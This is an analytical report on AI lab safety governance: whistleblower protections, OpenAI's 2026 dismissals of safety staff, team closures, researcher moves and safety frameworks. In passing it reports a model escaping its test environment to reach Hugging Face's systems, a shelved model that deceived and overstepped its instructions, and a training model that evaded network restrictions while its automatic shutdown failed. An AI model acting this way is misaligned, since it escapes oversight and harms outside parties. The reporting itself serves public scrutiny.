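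In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. This was the proposal's best chance of a vote, because Congress treats that bill as one it must pass. A broader draft law, the Great American AI Act, also includes whistleblower provisions. All of these were still proposals in August.

Sayidali and colleagues illustrate the federal gap with an incident from 2026. During a cybersecurity evaluation, an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment by exploiting an unknown vulnerability and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It is unclear whether any law would have protected an employee who foresaw this and warned the government. Congress passed its main whistleblower laws for finance only after the collapse of Enron and the 2008 financial crisis. Sayidali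 and colleagues argue that Congress can act on AI before a disaster because it already has enough evidence of how companies keep insiders quiet.

The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive protects more people but covers fewer kinds of report. It protects employees, contractors, job applicants, and relatives who might suffer retaliation. The protection for relatives matters in AI because both spouses often work in the industry in the San Francisco Bay Area, according to LawAI. The EU's AI Office opened a confidential reporting channel in November 2025, and the directive has applied to breaches of the EU's AI Act since August 2026. The directive also protects people who go public after the authorities fail to act in time, or when the public faces imminent danger, which is close to the last-resort principle that the labs have not accepted.

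The EU's whistleblower directive covers only breaches of EU law, so it doesn't protect a researcher with a serious concern about a lawful practice. It also does little for most staff of the leading labs, who work in the United States or Britain. British whistleblower law has covered likely dangers to anyone's health or safety since 1998, even legal ones, so Google DeepMind's London staff may have better protection than their Californian colleagues.

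### The October 2026 dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety team. OpenAI alleged that they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", in a statement quoted by CBS News (*OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). People told the Journal that the information had allegedly gone to an outside AI safety organisation (Sinkewicz, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*, 2026).

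Two of the three had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face incident. One was the technical contact for METR, an AI model evaluation organisation that OpenAI had asked to audit the incident independently. The third was a programme manager on the safety team.

On 8 October the three published a four-page letter about their dismissal. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that they denied any improper communication with METR. They also denied leaking the concerns, reported by The Information in September, about how well OpenAI could monitor its new Astra model. They urged OpenAI to keep its models easy to monitor and to honour its commitment to place outside auditors within the company. *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (Huo, 2026) reports their allegation that OpenAI had punished them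 for being outspoken about safety. OpenAI answered on 9 October that "a thorough investigation" had found violations of clear policies, according to *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (CBS News, 2026).

The METR contact said OpenAI had told him, though not in writing, that it was dismissing him because of how he communicated with the auditor. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. The programme manager said the company had accused her of accessing an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her this access for recruiting work, and the IT department had not completed her request to remove it. OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face incident.

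OpenAI has not disclosed what information it believes the three mishandled or which rules they broke, and no later statement appears to have settled this. It is also unclear what OpenAI had authorised its staff to share with METR. Without those details, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI punished a real breach, used a minor one as a pretext, or made a mistake. A company may have good reasons to keep the details of a personnel investigation private, and an employee who deals with an auditor can share too much.

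SB 53 would help the three only in some circumstances. The two who investigated the incident were probably covered employees, since their work involved assessing this kind of risk, but it is less clear whether the programme manager was. If OpenAI dismissed any of them partly for telling a manager about a catastrophic risk or a false public statement, the company would have to justify the dismissal in court. Whether any of them made such a report is not publicly known. A disclosure to METR would not qualify by itself, because METR is neither a public authority nor part of OpenAI.

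The three dismissed employees would have had a stronger case under the principles of the 2024 letter. Its signatories wanted staff to be able to take concerns to "an appropriate independent organization with relevant expertise", and METR fits that description well. OpenAI could still reasonably have objected if the three had passed on trade secrets that METR did not need, but it would have had to defend the dismissals on that narrower ground.

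The Hugging Face incident also shows why outside auditors matter. California requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, but loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Deception by a model and harm from a catastrophic risk count only in limited circumstances. Developers would probably not have to report a break-in that injured nobody and did limited damage. Beatrice Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, argues that for now the labs alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. OpenAI deserves some credit for inviting METR to investigate this one, since the law probably did not require it to.

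The three worried that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end METR's work or restrict its access. They also said that current employees had become afraid to speak up. They have a stake in saying so, but the employees' fear would be reasonable even if OpenAI was right to dismiss the three. Employees who do not know what their colleagues did wrong cannot tell how much they may safely say to an auditor, and many will probably say less than the rules allow.

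## Closed safety teams, dismissals and layoffs

The three people OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 had worked in a safety organisation that the company repeatedly reorganised. Between May 2024 and February 2026 it closed its Superalignment, AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment teams. The Financial Times then reported that it had closed a fourth, Preparedness, but OpenAI denies this. Critics have tended to treat each closure as proof that OpenAI gave up the work, while the company has usually answered that other teams continue it.

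Closing a team, losing its people and dropping a safety practice are separate events. A lab can close a team but move all its members and their tests to another department. It can keep a team on the organisation chart after its most experienced members have left. It can also keep the team and its people but give them a week for tests that used to take months, and outsiders may not notice.

### Superalignment and the April 2024 dismissals

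In July 2023, OpenAI created its Superalignment team, led by Sutskever and Leike, and gave it four years to work out how to control AI systems much more capable than people. The company publicly promised the team 20% of its computing power, which Lawfare considered a serious commitment for a company whose main expense is computing.

OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, but the team apparently received far less. Tech Brew summarises a New Yorker investigation that put its share at about 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware. The promise excluded computing power OpenAI bought later, but total capacity would have had to grow tenfold in the ten months before the team closed for the promised amount to equal even 2% of it.

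OpenAI had dismissed one member of the team, Leopold Aschenbrenner, in April 2024. The Information reported that the company accused him and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, of leaking information. Aschenbrenner later said he had sent three outside researchers a planning document on safety and security for comments, after removing anything sensitive, and that this was the supposed leak. He also said OpenAI had earlier reprimanded him for sending directors a memo about weak security. OpenAI denied that his security concerns had led to his dismissal. Outsiders cannot settle this without seeing the document, and the same difficulty arose with the dismissals of October 2026.

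Sutskever and Leike announced their departures in mid-May. Sutskever made no public complaint and said he was confident that OpenAI would build safe AI. Leike wrote that he had disagreed with the company's leaders about its priorities for quite some time. He said his team had been "sailing against the wind" and "struggling for compute", as quoted by Lawfare, and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" at OpenAI. He wanted the company to put much more effort into security, monitoring and preparing for its next models. Altman replied that Leike was right and that OpenAI had a lot more to do.

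OpenAI closed the team within days and said it would integrate the work more deeply into its other research. John Schulman, a co-founder, took charge of alignment, the work of getting AI systems to do what their developers intend, but he too had left by August. Fortune named him and seven other safety researchers who had left, and reported Kokotajlo's estimate that only about 16 of some 30 people working on the safety of highly capable AI remained. Kokotajlo described the departures as uncoordinated, with people giving up individually. The departures therefore put less pressure on managers than a joint resignation would have, and OpenAI lost many of the people best able to object to its next decision.

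Lawfare concluded that OpenAI had probably stopped taking catastrophic risk seriously. Leike's complaint supports a narrower conclusion, that the company did not give its long-term research the computing power it had promised. This shortfall began while the team still existed, so closing the team cannot have caused it. Other staff were still testing new models for dangerous abilities, although this testing turned out to be rushed.

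### AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment

The AGI Readiness team advised OpenAI on whether the company and the world were ready for the highly capable AI it was trying to build. Its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned in October 2024 because he wanted to publish more freely than he could at a company. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading lab was ready. OpenAI moved the team's economists to its new chief economist and the others to existing teams, but by Campbell's account about half of the team left.

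The Obsolete Newsletter described the closure as another step away from OpenAI's original mission. In this case the work was harder to hand over than a set of tests would have been. An economist can study jobs from any department, but telling a company that it is unready is much more awkward once nobody is assigned to do it.

In February 2026, OpenAI closed Mission Alignment, a team of six or seven people whose job was to explain the company's mission to staff and the public. Press accounts often exaggerate the loss. Both The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* and Gizmodo describe the team as the successor to Superalignment. OpenAI called the change routine for a fast-moving company and reassigned the team's members. Their leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist" and resigned that July.

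### The 2026 reorganisation and Preparedness

Four days after Achiam resigned, news came that Johannes Heidecke was leaving too. He had been head of safety systems since 2024, and his staff worked on alignment and tested models for dangerous abilities. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told employees that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, whose new title was vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems under her.

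Chen gave two reasons in his memo. He wanted safety staff to have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches, according to The Next Web. He also wrote that OpenAI was training models "at a much faster cadence" and that "release cycles have come down greatly in turn", WIRED reported. OpenAI might equally have responded to this faster pace by slowing down.

Other senior people left that summer. Axios lists Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams, and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, who stayed less than a year.

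In mid-August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had closed its Preparedness team at the end of July. The team assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, repeated the report and added OpenAI's response a day later: "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The company said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI that improves itself, all reporting to Jain.

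The two sides disagree less than this suggests. The Financial Times had also written that senior staff in existing teams now handled each subject, and nobody appears to have lost a job. CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* quotes Greg Brockman defending the restructuring as "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development", so OpenAI had plainly changed something. The more important question is whether anybody still has the time and authority to judge a model's risks as a whole. Whether several leaders under one executive still make up a team is mostly a question of wording.

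### Google, Microsoft and Meta

Google kept its Ethical AI group but lost both of the group's leaders. In December 2020 Timnit Gebru objected when managers told her to withdraw a paper on the harms of large language models or take her name off it. She set conditions for staying. Google announced that it had accepted her resignation, but she said it had fired her. Two months later Google fired her co-leader, Margaret Mitchell, who had reportedly been searching her own email for evidence of how the company had treated Gebru. Google said Mitchell had moved confidential files out of the company. The day before firing her, it had put the group under Marian Croak, a vice president. The responsible AI department was now larger on the organisation chart, but its researchers had learned that they could lose their jobs over a critical paper.

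Microsoft spread safety work across product teams before OpenAI did. Its ethics and society team, which helped product designers apply the company's AI principles, had about 30 people in 2020. In October 2022 Microsoft moved most of them into product teams. An executive told the staff that senior managers were pressing hard to get OpenAI's newest models to customers quickly, according to a recording obtained by Platformer. About seven people stayed in the central team, and Microsoft laid them off in March 2023, during a cut of 10,000 jobs.

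Microsoft kept a separate Office of Responsible AI, which writes its rules, and said it was spending more on responsible AI overall. But former members of the team it cut told Platformer that designers often could not see how the rules applied to their products, and that showing them had been the team's job. The case suggests that dispersing most of a team's members is risky because the few who remain are easy to cut.

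Meta laid off part of its Responsible AI team in 2023 and moved most of the rest to its generative AI product group that November. In October 2025 it cut about 600 AI jobs, but these were mostly in general research, products and infrastructure, so they are poor evidence about its commitment to safety. The same week it cut staff who reviewed products for privacy and other risks, and said automated checks could do much of their work. These cuts bear more directly on safety, because Meta was replacing reviewers who could object to a launch with software that applies rules written in advance.

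### What happened to the practices at OpenAI

OpenAI still publishes safety reports. David Robinson, who ran the safety team's transparency work, oversaw reports for 12 launches before he resigned in October 2026. But OpenAI has not published one for every release, even when its Preparedness team was intact. In April 2025 it released GPT-4.1 without a safety report because it did not consider the model to be at the frontier. California's SB 53 now requires large developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model, so publication no longer depends on staff who believe in it.

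Testing time, for which no law sets a minimum, has shrunk the most. A person who tested GPT-4 before its 2023 release told the Financial Times that the work had taken six months. For GPT-4o, in May 2024, the Preparedness team had about a week, and employees told The Washington Post that OpenAI planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. By April 2025, testers had only days for some models, according to the Financial Times. OpenAI said it had cut no corners on GPT-4o and has attributed some of the later time savings to automated tests. That explanation is plausible for tests a computer can mark, but less so for dangers that people find by experimenting with a model for weeks.

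The worst cuts to the time available therefore began while OpenAI had a separate team for catastrophic risk, more than two years before it reorganised that team, so having such a team evidently did not guarantee enough time.

Outside testing continues at OpenAI, but the company sets the terms. It invited METR to audit the Hugging Face incident and has since dismissed the person who was its main contact with METR. SB 53 requires large developers to disclose the extent to which they used outside evaluators, but a developer can comply by saying it used none.

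OpenAI's frontier safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, is still in force. In May 2026, the company published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet Californian and European law. OpenAI (2026) wrote that the older framework "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks. The *Frontier Governance Framework* explains that the Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently and apply to models below the law's computing-power threshold.

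OpenAI can also loosen its own framework whenever it likes. In April 2025 it stopped tracking a model's ability to persuade people as a risk under the framework, and it allowed itself to relax its safeguards if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. The written framework remained in place but became somewhat weaker, and the change was unrelated to closing a team.

In August 2026 the company began rewriting the framework again. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026), it also restricted its models' network access further and paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. "Critical" is the framework's highest level of danger. Models one level below need safeguards before release, and Critical models also need them during development. Pausing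 the run was expensive, and OpenAI did it within weeks of the supposed end of Preparedness.

### The shelved model and Robinson's resignation

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. Jain said it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model had shown what OpenAI considered high levels of deception and would go beyond its instructions without checking back. OpenAI had expected a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026).

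This puts the norm against releasing a model that fails its alignment tests on the third step of the scale, though the loss was moderate. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra only that month, so it still had a strong product to sell, and Mowshowitz recorded the release of a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Leike, Brundage, Heidecke and Agarwal had all left by then, which is some evidence for the fourth step too, but Jain had led safety teams under Heidecke, so the decision did not fall to newcomers.

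Five days after the announcement, The Atlantic published Robinson's essay explaining his resignation. He had spent three and a half years at OpenAI and had led the drafting of its current framework. He wrote that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care (The News International, 2026, *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*). He argued that new rules and laws would not be enough because the problem was the culture. He repeated this to NPR, calling the culture "broken" (Simon, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*).

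爱范儿's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026) gives the fullest account of Robinson's argument. He criticized "iterative deployment", OpenAI's policy of releasing a system, finding its faults in use and then fixing them. He argued that the policy makes occasional failures certain and that the failures grow as models become more capable. He cited the Hugging Face incident and a later one, after OpenAI had strengthened its controls, in which a model in training got around its network restrictions. The monitoring system alerted staff but failed to shut the model down automatically as designed.

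Robinson also quoted Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had joined OpenAI's board a few weeks earlier. Christiano had written of a real risk that accelerating AI progress would soon lead to a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control. Robinson reasoned that, if so, developers may get no second attempt and need to get things nearly right the first time. He wanted labs to work like nuclear plants and busy airports, with slow planning and several layers of protection, so that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster. He said he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience in aviation safety, nuclear safety or controlling risk in the financial system.

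This last claim is weak evidence, since OpenAI employs thousands of people and Robinson cannot have met them all. The comparison with nuclear plants also has limits. Engineers can design backup systems for a reactor because they know fairly well how reactors fail, but nobody yet has a complete definition of an aligned model, and a model may behave better when it recognises a test. Robinson accepts this and wants a new science of alignment before anyone builds much stronger models, which is a far larger demand than hiring aviation engineers.

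Many readers responded by attacking Robinson's motives. On the forum Hacker News, where the essay drew 146 comments, people complained about tiresome resignation letters from people whose shares had already vested. Elsewhere, others wanted anyone who quit on grounds of conscience to disclose how much stock they had sold. A defender answered that people without money cannot afford to speak out, and that being able to afford it does not make a person wrong. The defender's case is stronger, because readers can check most of Robinson's argument, including the failed shutdown, against OpenAI's own reports. His shares would matter more if his argument relied on facts that only he knew.

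OpenAI replied that it continues to strengthen its safety and security practices. The paused training run and the model it had shelved that same week are some evidence of this. In a separate policy statement, OpenAI promised to promote international approaches to deciding when AI development "should slow or stop".

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is good evidence that it won't release whatever it builds, but it only partly answers Robinson. Withholding a model protects customers, but Astra had already deceived people inside OpenAI, and the model that attacked Hugging Face was also unreleased. Pausing the run came closer to what he asked for, because it reduced the danger during development. But OpenAI paused it only after a serious failure, which is the pattern he objected to.

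### Does spreading safety work strengthen it?

OpenAI's best argument for integration comes from the same incidents. When the main danger was that customers would misuse a finished product, a separate team could check the model shortly before launch. A model that can break into other companies' computers during a test must be contained much earlier, by people who understand its training and can change it. Safety staff who work alongside the researchers are better placed to do this than a team that receives the model at the end.

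The main objection is that Glaese is responsible for new research as well as safety, and her superior, Chen, oversees the pace of research. Critics cited by The Next Web argue that a safety team inside research has less power to delay a product than one that reports separately. For example, a safety lead who wants another month of testing may now have to ask a manager who would miss a deadline by agreeing.

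Dividing the work by subject also makes some risks easier to miss. The biology lead might find that a model gives moderately useful advice on growing a pathogen, while the cybersecurity lead finds that it can sometimes break into a laboratory's computers. Each result could fall below its own danger threshold, but someone who could use both abilities would be more dangerous than either result suggests. At OpenAI, Jain now has to consider such results together while also running the rest of safety.

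OpenAI's actions after the reorganisation give its claim some support. Within about two months it had paused a major training run and shelved a nearly finished model, so the new structure did not stop safety staff from delaying work. But the failed automatic shutdown also happened in this period, during the stage of development that integration was supposed to make safer. OpenAI also had other reasons to be careful that summer. It had just let a model attack another company, it was preparing to sell shares to the public, and 42 state attorneys general were investigating it. With that much scrutiny, managers might have shelved the same model under the old structure.

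The departures are clearer evidence against Chen's promise that integration would give safety staff more influence. If it did, senior people would probably stay to use that influence, but Heidecke, the head of safety, left just as integration began. Heidecke may have had other reasons for leaving. Still, OpenAI has announced closer integration at least three times since May 2024, and experienced safety staff left around the time of each announcement.

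Moving safety staff into research is less risky if someone outside research can still stop a launch. OpenAI's board has a safety committee that can delay a release, and the board gained a director who understands the technical work when Christiano joined. But the committee gets most of its information from employees, and those who might report problems now work for the managers whose launch it would delay.

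## Safety researchers moving between labs

Several researchers who left OpenAI's safety teams in 2024 continued similar work at Anthropic. Moves like these seem to have gathered many of the most safety-minded researchers in one company, rather than making other labs more careful by bringing safety norms to them. The best-known safety practices seem to have spread mainly in other ways.

### The main moves

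In the most important move, Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice president of research, left in 2020 with his sister Daniela and several other researchers, partly over safety, and they founded Anthropic the following year (Fortune, 2025).

Jan Leike has worked on safety at three labs. He moved from DeepMind to OpenAI in 2021 and joined Anthropic in May 2024, about two weeks after announcing his resignation. His team at Anthropic took up the problems he had studied at OpenAI, such as how people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Some of his former colleagues followed, including Jan Hendrik Kirchner. According to *OpenAI cofounder John Schulman is joining Mira Murati’s startup* (Goldman, 2025), Schulman arrived at Anthropic in August but stayed only about six months before joining Murati's startup, Thinking Machines Lab.

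Andrea Vallone also moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in early 2026. She had led OpenAI's research on how ChatGPT should respond to users in mental distress (Gülen, 2026, *“Code Red” memo triggers strategic reorganization at OpenAI*). Anthropic was therefore recruiting people who worked on everyday harms to users as well as specialists in catastrophic risk.

Fewer people are known to have moved the other way, but one took a senior post. In February 2026 OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic as head of preparedness, a job it had advertised at about $550,000 a year. Altman called him "by far the best candidate", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety*. He ran the team for about five months, then moved to studying the implications of self-improving AI after the disputed reorganisation that July, according to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team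 that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). OpenAI's framework was already more than two years old when he arrived, and what he changed is not publicly known.

Safety researchers who change employers may also change research areas. According to The Next Web, Lilian Weng led safety systems at OpenAI before Johannes Heidecke. She then co-founded Thinking Machines, which she left in July 2026. Within days, The Information reported that she was returning to OpenAI to work on self-improving AI, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026). That work could include safety research, but its main purpose is to speed up AI development.

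Other researchers left the labs for organisations that check the labs' work. Beth Barnes, formerly of OpenAI, built the evaluation group that became METR. Paul Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 to found the research nonprofit from which METR later separated. In 2024 he became head of safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. Britain's equivalent institute recruited Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Jade Leung from OpenAI's governance team.

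Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team for METR in August 2026. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), he argued that competition pushes every leading lab to underinvest in safety because the consequences of falling behind are too severe. If he is right, researchers do little to fix this by moving to a more careful lab, but at an outside evaluator they can at least put pressure on all the labs.

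People also move from the safety community into labs. Joe Carlsmith spent nearly seven years at Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety work, before joining Anthropic in November 2025 to help design Claude's character. He described the move in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025).

### Noncompetes and garden leave

Leike could change labs in about two weeks partly because he worked in California. The state does not enforce noncompete agreements, which stop people from joining or founding a rival for a set time after they leave. Departing researchers must still protect trade secrets, so they can use their judgement about what makes a good test but cannot take the test questions with them.

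Moving is slower for Google DeepMind's staff in Britain. British courts enforce a noncompete if the employer can show it is reasonable. According to the Department for Business and Trade's *Working paper on options for reform of non-compete clauses in employment contracts* (2025), about 5 million employees in Great Britain have a noncompete, which typically lasts around six months. Many people obey clauses that a court might reject, since whoever loses generally pays the other side's legal costs.

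According to former DeepMind employees cited by TechSpot, the company often imposed six-month noncompetes on people working on projects like Gemini and year-long ones on senior researchers. Some spend that time on garden leave, when their employer keeps paying them but bars them from working. Labs replace their leading models every few months, so a researcher who sits out a year will know much less about the models in use by the end of it.

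Garden leave makes quitting less frightening because the employee's salary continues, but their shares may stop vesting. The law firm Slaughter and May advises employers to check that they can stop vesting on the day someone gives notice, because an employee with a 12-month notice period could otherwise keep earning shares for a year while at home.

These rules probably affect moves between labs more than moves to METR or a government institute. Neither competes with a lab, so a noncompete would not normally stop anyone from joining. Garden leave usually would, because someone on garden leave is still employed.

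The British rules may soon change. Сизов (2026) reports in *Велика Британія планує скасувати правила неконкуренції, що розлютили ШІ стартапи* that in September 2026 Inherent Labs, an AI startup founded by former DeepMind staff, published a letter from 20 founders calling for an end to noncompetes, long notice periods and garden leave. On 9 October the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, announced legislation on noncompetes. He said some companies had gone "too far", as James (2026) reported in *Non-compete clauses which ‘trap’ workers to be prevented under new law*. Crane (2026) writes in *Legislation on Non-Compete Clauses* that the government wants to stop the clauses from being a "drag on innovation".

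The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the government would also look at long notice periods. But Law360's *Budget Offers Slim Clarity On UK's Employment Law Priorities* reports that the Budget that followed left employers with little clarity about any of this. Ward-Brennan's *Banning non-competes is a hollow victory* (2026) gives one reason for caution, which is that companies could use garden leave more.

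Two other possible responses would matter more for safety norms. The Department for Business and Trade warns that employers might share less information internally, or take deferred pay away from people who join competitors. Safety staff who see less of a project are less likely to notice its dangers. Taking away deferred pay would give a lab much the same hold over staff leaving for a rival as OpenAI had over departing staff in general before 2024.

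### Flow and retention data

The most detailed recent figures on moves between labs come from Zeki Data, a British data firm that used public information to track 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies up to August 2026. In the previous 12 months, 25% of those who left Google DeepMind went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI (Nolan, 2026, *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*).

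Zeki also found that in 2025 Anthropic hired 22 people for each one who left, while OpenAI hired 5.7 and Meta hired 3. Google DeepMind's ratio of hires to departures fell from about 12 in the spring of 2023 to about 2 in the summer of 2026.

A fast-growing company will have a high ratio even if many people quit, so these ratios can mislead as measures of loyalty. Zeki's growth rates allow a rough correction. If a lab hires r people for each one who leaves, its net growth is r − 1 times the number of departures. Anthropic's research and engineering staff have grown by about 152% a year since 2022. If that rate held in 2025, Anthropic lost 152 ÷ 21, or about 7 people for every 100 it had at the start of the year. OpenAI, growing by 97%, lost 97 ÷ 4.7, or about 21. On this estimate, OpenAI lost staff at about three times Anthropic's rate, rather than the nearly four times that the raw ratios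 suggest.

SignalFire, a venture capital firm, found a similar pattern in 2025. Engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse, and the ratio between DeepMind and Anthropic was almost 11 to 1 (Fortune, 2025). If these ratios count people, some of the imbalance reflects the labs' different sizes. For example, if OpenAI had three times as many engineers as Anthropic and both lost the same percentage to each other, OpenAI would lose three engineers to Anthropic for every one it gained.

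SignalFire's retention figures are closer together. Its own summary, *#2 AI Labs*, reports that 80% of Anthropic's hires were still there at the end of their second year, compared with 78% at DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. The figures cover only people who had joined at least two years earlier, when Anthropic was much smaller. They therefore leave out most of its current staff, who joined a larger and richer company.

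The results also depend on who is counted. Zeki's ratio shows Meta growing quickly in 2025, while People in AI's figures show almost equal numbers of hires and departures. People in AI counted only research scientists, whereas Zeki included several kinds of engineer. Both firms rely on public information, and people who move discreetly may not update their profiles for months.

Neither Zeki nor SignalFire separates safety researchers from everyone else, which is the most serious weakness. Most of the people who moved probably work on making models more capable, like Noam Shazeer, a co-leader of Gemini who went to OpenAI in June 2026. The evidence on safety staff is little more than lists of names and Kokotajlo's count of departures from OpenAI, and nobody has a comparable count for the other labs. The named moves suggest that safety staff have also moved mainly to Anthropic, but most press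 coverage is of prominent people, whose choices may not be typical.

### Where the safety frameworks came from

Frontier safety frameworks are a good test of whether researchers bring practices with them when they change labs, because three labs adopted such frameworks within eight months and published the texts. The first versions had a lot in common.

| Lab | First published | How it graded danger | When it would test again |
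|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | AI Safety Levels, modelled on biosafety levels for laboratories | After a fourfold rise in effective compute |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | Low, medium, high or critical, for each of four kinds of risk | After a twofold rise |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | Critical Capability Levels in four areas | After a sixfold rise |

Effective compute is the computing power used to train a model, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. Three labs working separately would be unlikely to settle on the same unusual unit for scheduling their tests, so they presumably copied one another or drew on the same source.

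Staff leaving Anthropic are a poor explanation for the two rivals' frameworks. No senior safety researcher is known to have left Anthropic in those eight months to write a framework for either company, and Aleksander Mądry, who led OpenAI's Preparedness team, came from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

The idea was also older than Anthropic's policy. In *Exodus at OpenAI*, Kokotajlo told Goldman (2024) about a 2022 plan for people at OpenAI and across the industry to evaluate the long-term risks of highly capable AI. They would get companies to commit voluntarily to how they would react when a model crossed a dangerous threshold, and the results would then serve as a template for legislation. In May 2023, researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Christiano's nonprofit published a joint paper on testing models for extreme risks. People at all three labs were therefore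 working together on the main component of a safety framework before any lab had one.

METR, then still part of Christiano's nonprofit, has the best claim to have combined these ideas into a policy. Its staff had tested early versions of GPT-4 and Claude for the ability to copy themselves and acquire resources. Anthropic credited METR with originating the approach when it published its framework. Barnes and Christiano had both come from OpenAI, so staff movement did contribute, but years earlier and through an outside adviser.

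Government summits explain much of the timing of labs' safety policies. Britain asked leading labs to publish their policies before the summit it held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Less than a week before that summit, OpenAI announced its Preparedness team and its plan to write a policy. Google DeepMind published its framework four days before the next summit, in Seoul, and said the framework was informed by discussion of "Responsible Capability Scaling", the British government's name for this kind of policy.

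A public promise with a deadline explains Meta's safety framework much better than the beliefs of its staff do. In Seoul, Meta and 15 other companies promised to publish frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and Meta published its own a week before that summit. It had not recruited a large safety team from Anthropic or METR, and Goldman notes that its chief scientist at the time, Yann LeCun, thought the safety community's fears were overhyped.

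The safety community therefore seems to have supplied most of the content of the labs' safety policies, METR the form, and summits the deadlines. Movement between labs added little. Once Anthropic had published its policy, its rivals could copy the design without hiring anyone, and might have looked careless if they had published nothing.

That conclusion applies only to the written policies. Experienced people may matter much more for running the tests well, for instance by noticing that a model failed a task because of a software fault rather than a lack of ability. A recruit could considerably improve how a lab runs its tests without changing the framework.

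### How a research method spread

Sparse autoencoders, a tool for studying what happens inside a language model, spread in a similar way. A model represents ideas as patterns of activity across many artificial neurons, and a single neuron may respond to things as unrelated as Korean text and academic citations. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite each pattern as a combination of a few features from a long list. Training penalises it for rebuilding the pattern inaccurately and for using many features at once. As a result, many features come to have one recognisable meaning.

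In October 2023 Anthropic used sparse autoencoders to split 512 neurons of a very small model into more than 4,000 features. A group of mostly independent researchers had posted similar results a few weeks earlier. The following June OpenAI reported extracting 16 million features from GPT-4, and in July Google DeepMind released more than 400 sparse autoencoders for its open Gemma models.

OpenAI could work from the published papers, and there is no sign that it needed to hire anyone from Anthropic's team. Neel Nanda, who leads this research at Google DeepMind, had worked on Anthropic's interpretability team, but he left well before Anthropic published these results. He too must have learned the technique from other people's papers or from his own team's work. He had learned at Anthropic how to study a model's internals, which presumably helped him see early that the method was worth trying.

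It also helped that he could judge when to stop pursuing a line of research, which is difficult to learn from a paper. In March 2025 his team reported that sparse autoencoders did worse than simpler methods at detecting harmful requests, and it moved much of its effort to other work.

Researchers moving between labs may become more important as labs publish less. Google DeepMind has introduced a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI, and its stricter reviews have made it harder to publish work that exposes weaknesses in its products, according to a Financial Times report that Nolan cites. If a lab finds a better way to catch a model deceiving its users but keeps it secret for commercial reasons, other labs may learn of it only when a researcher moves, and trade secret law could prevent the researcher from sharing it.

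### When moving concentrates a norm

Suppose labs A and B each have 1,000 staff, including 100 safety researchers, and 40 of A's safety researchers move to B. Safety researchers now make up about 6% of A's staff (60 of 960) and about 13% of B's (140 of 1,040). The two labs together still have 200 safety researchers among 2,000 staff, so the norm has become more concentrated in B but no more common overall.

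The effect of such moves on overall safety depends partly on how much each additional researcher contributes. Suppose that every 50 safety researchers halve the chance that a lab misses a dangerous flaw in a model, and that labs A and B have 100 researchers each. Each lab then misses 25 of every 100 flaws. If 40 researchers move from A to B, A misses about 44 and B about 14, so the combined number of missed flaws rises from 50 to 58. B gains less than A loses because the first researchers on a team catch the most obvious problems.

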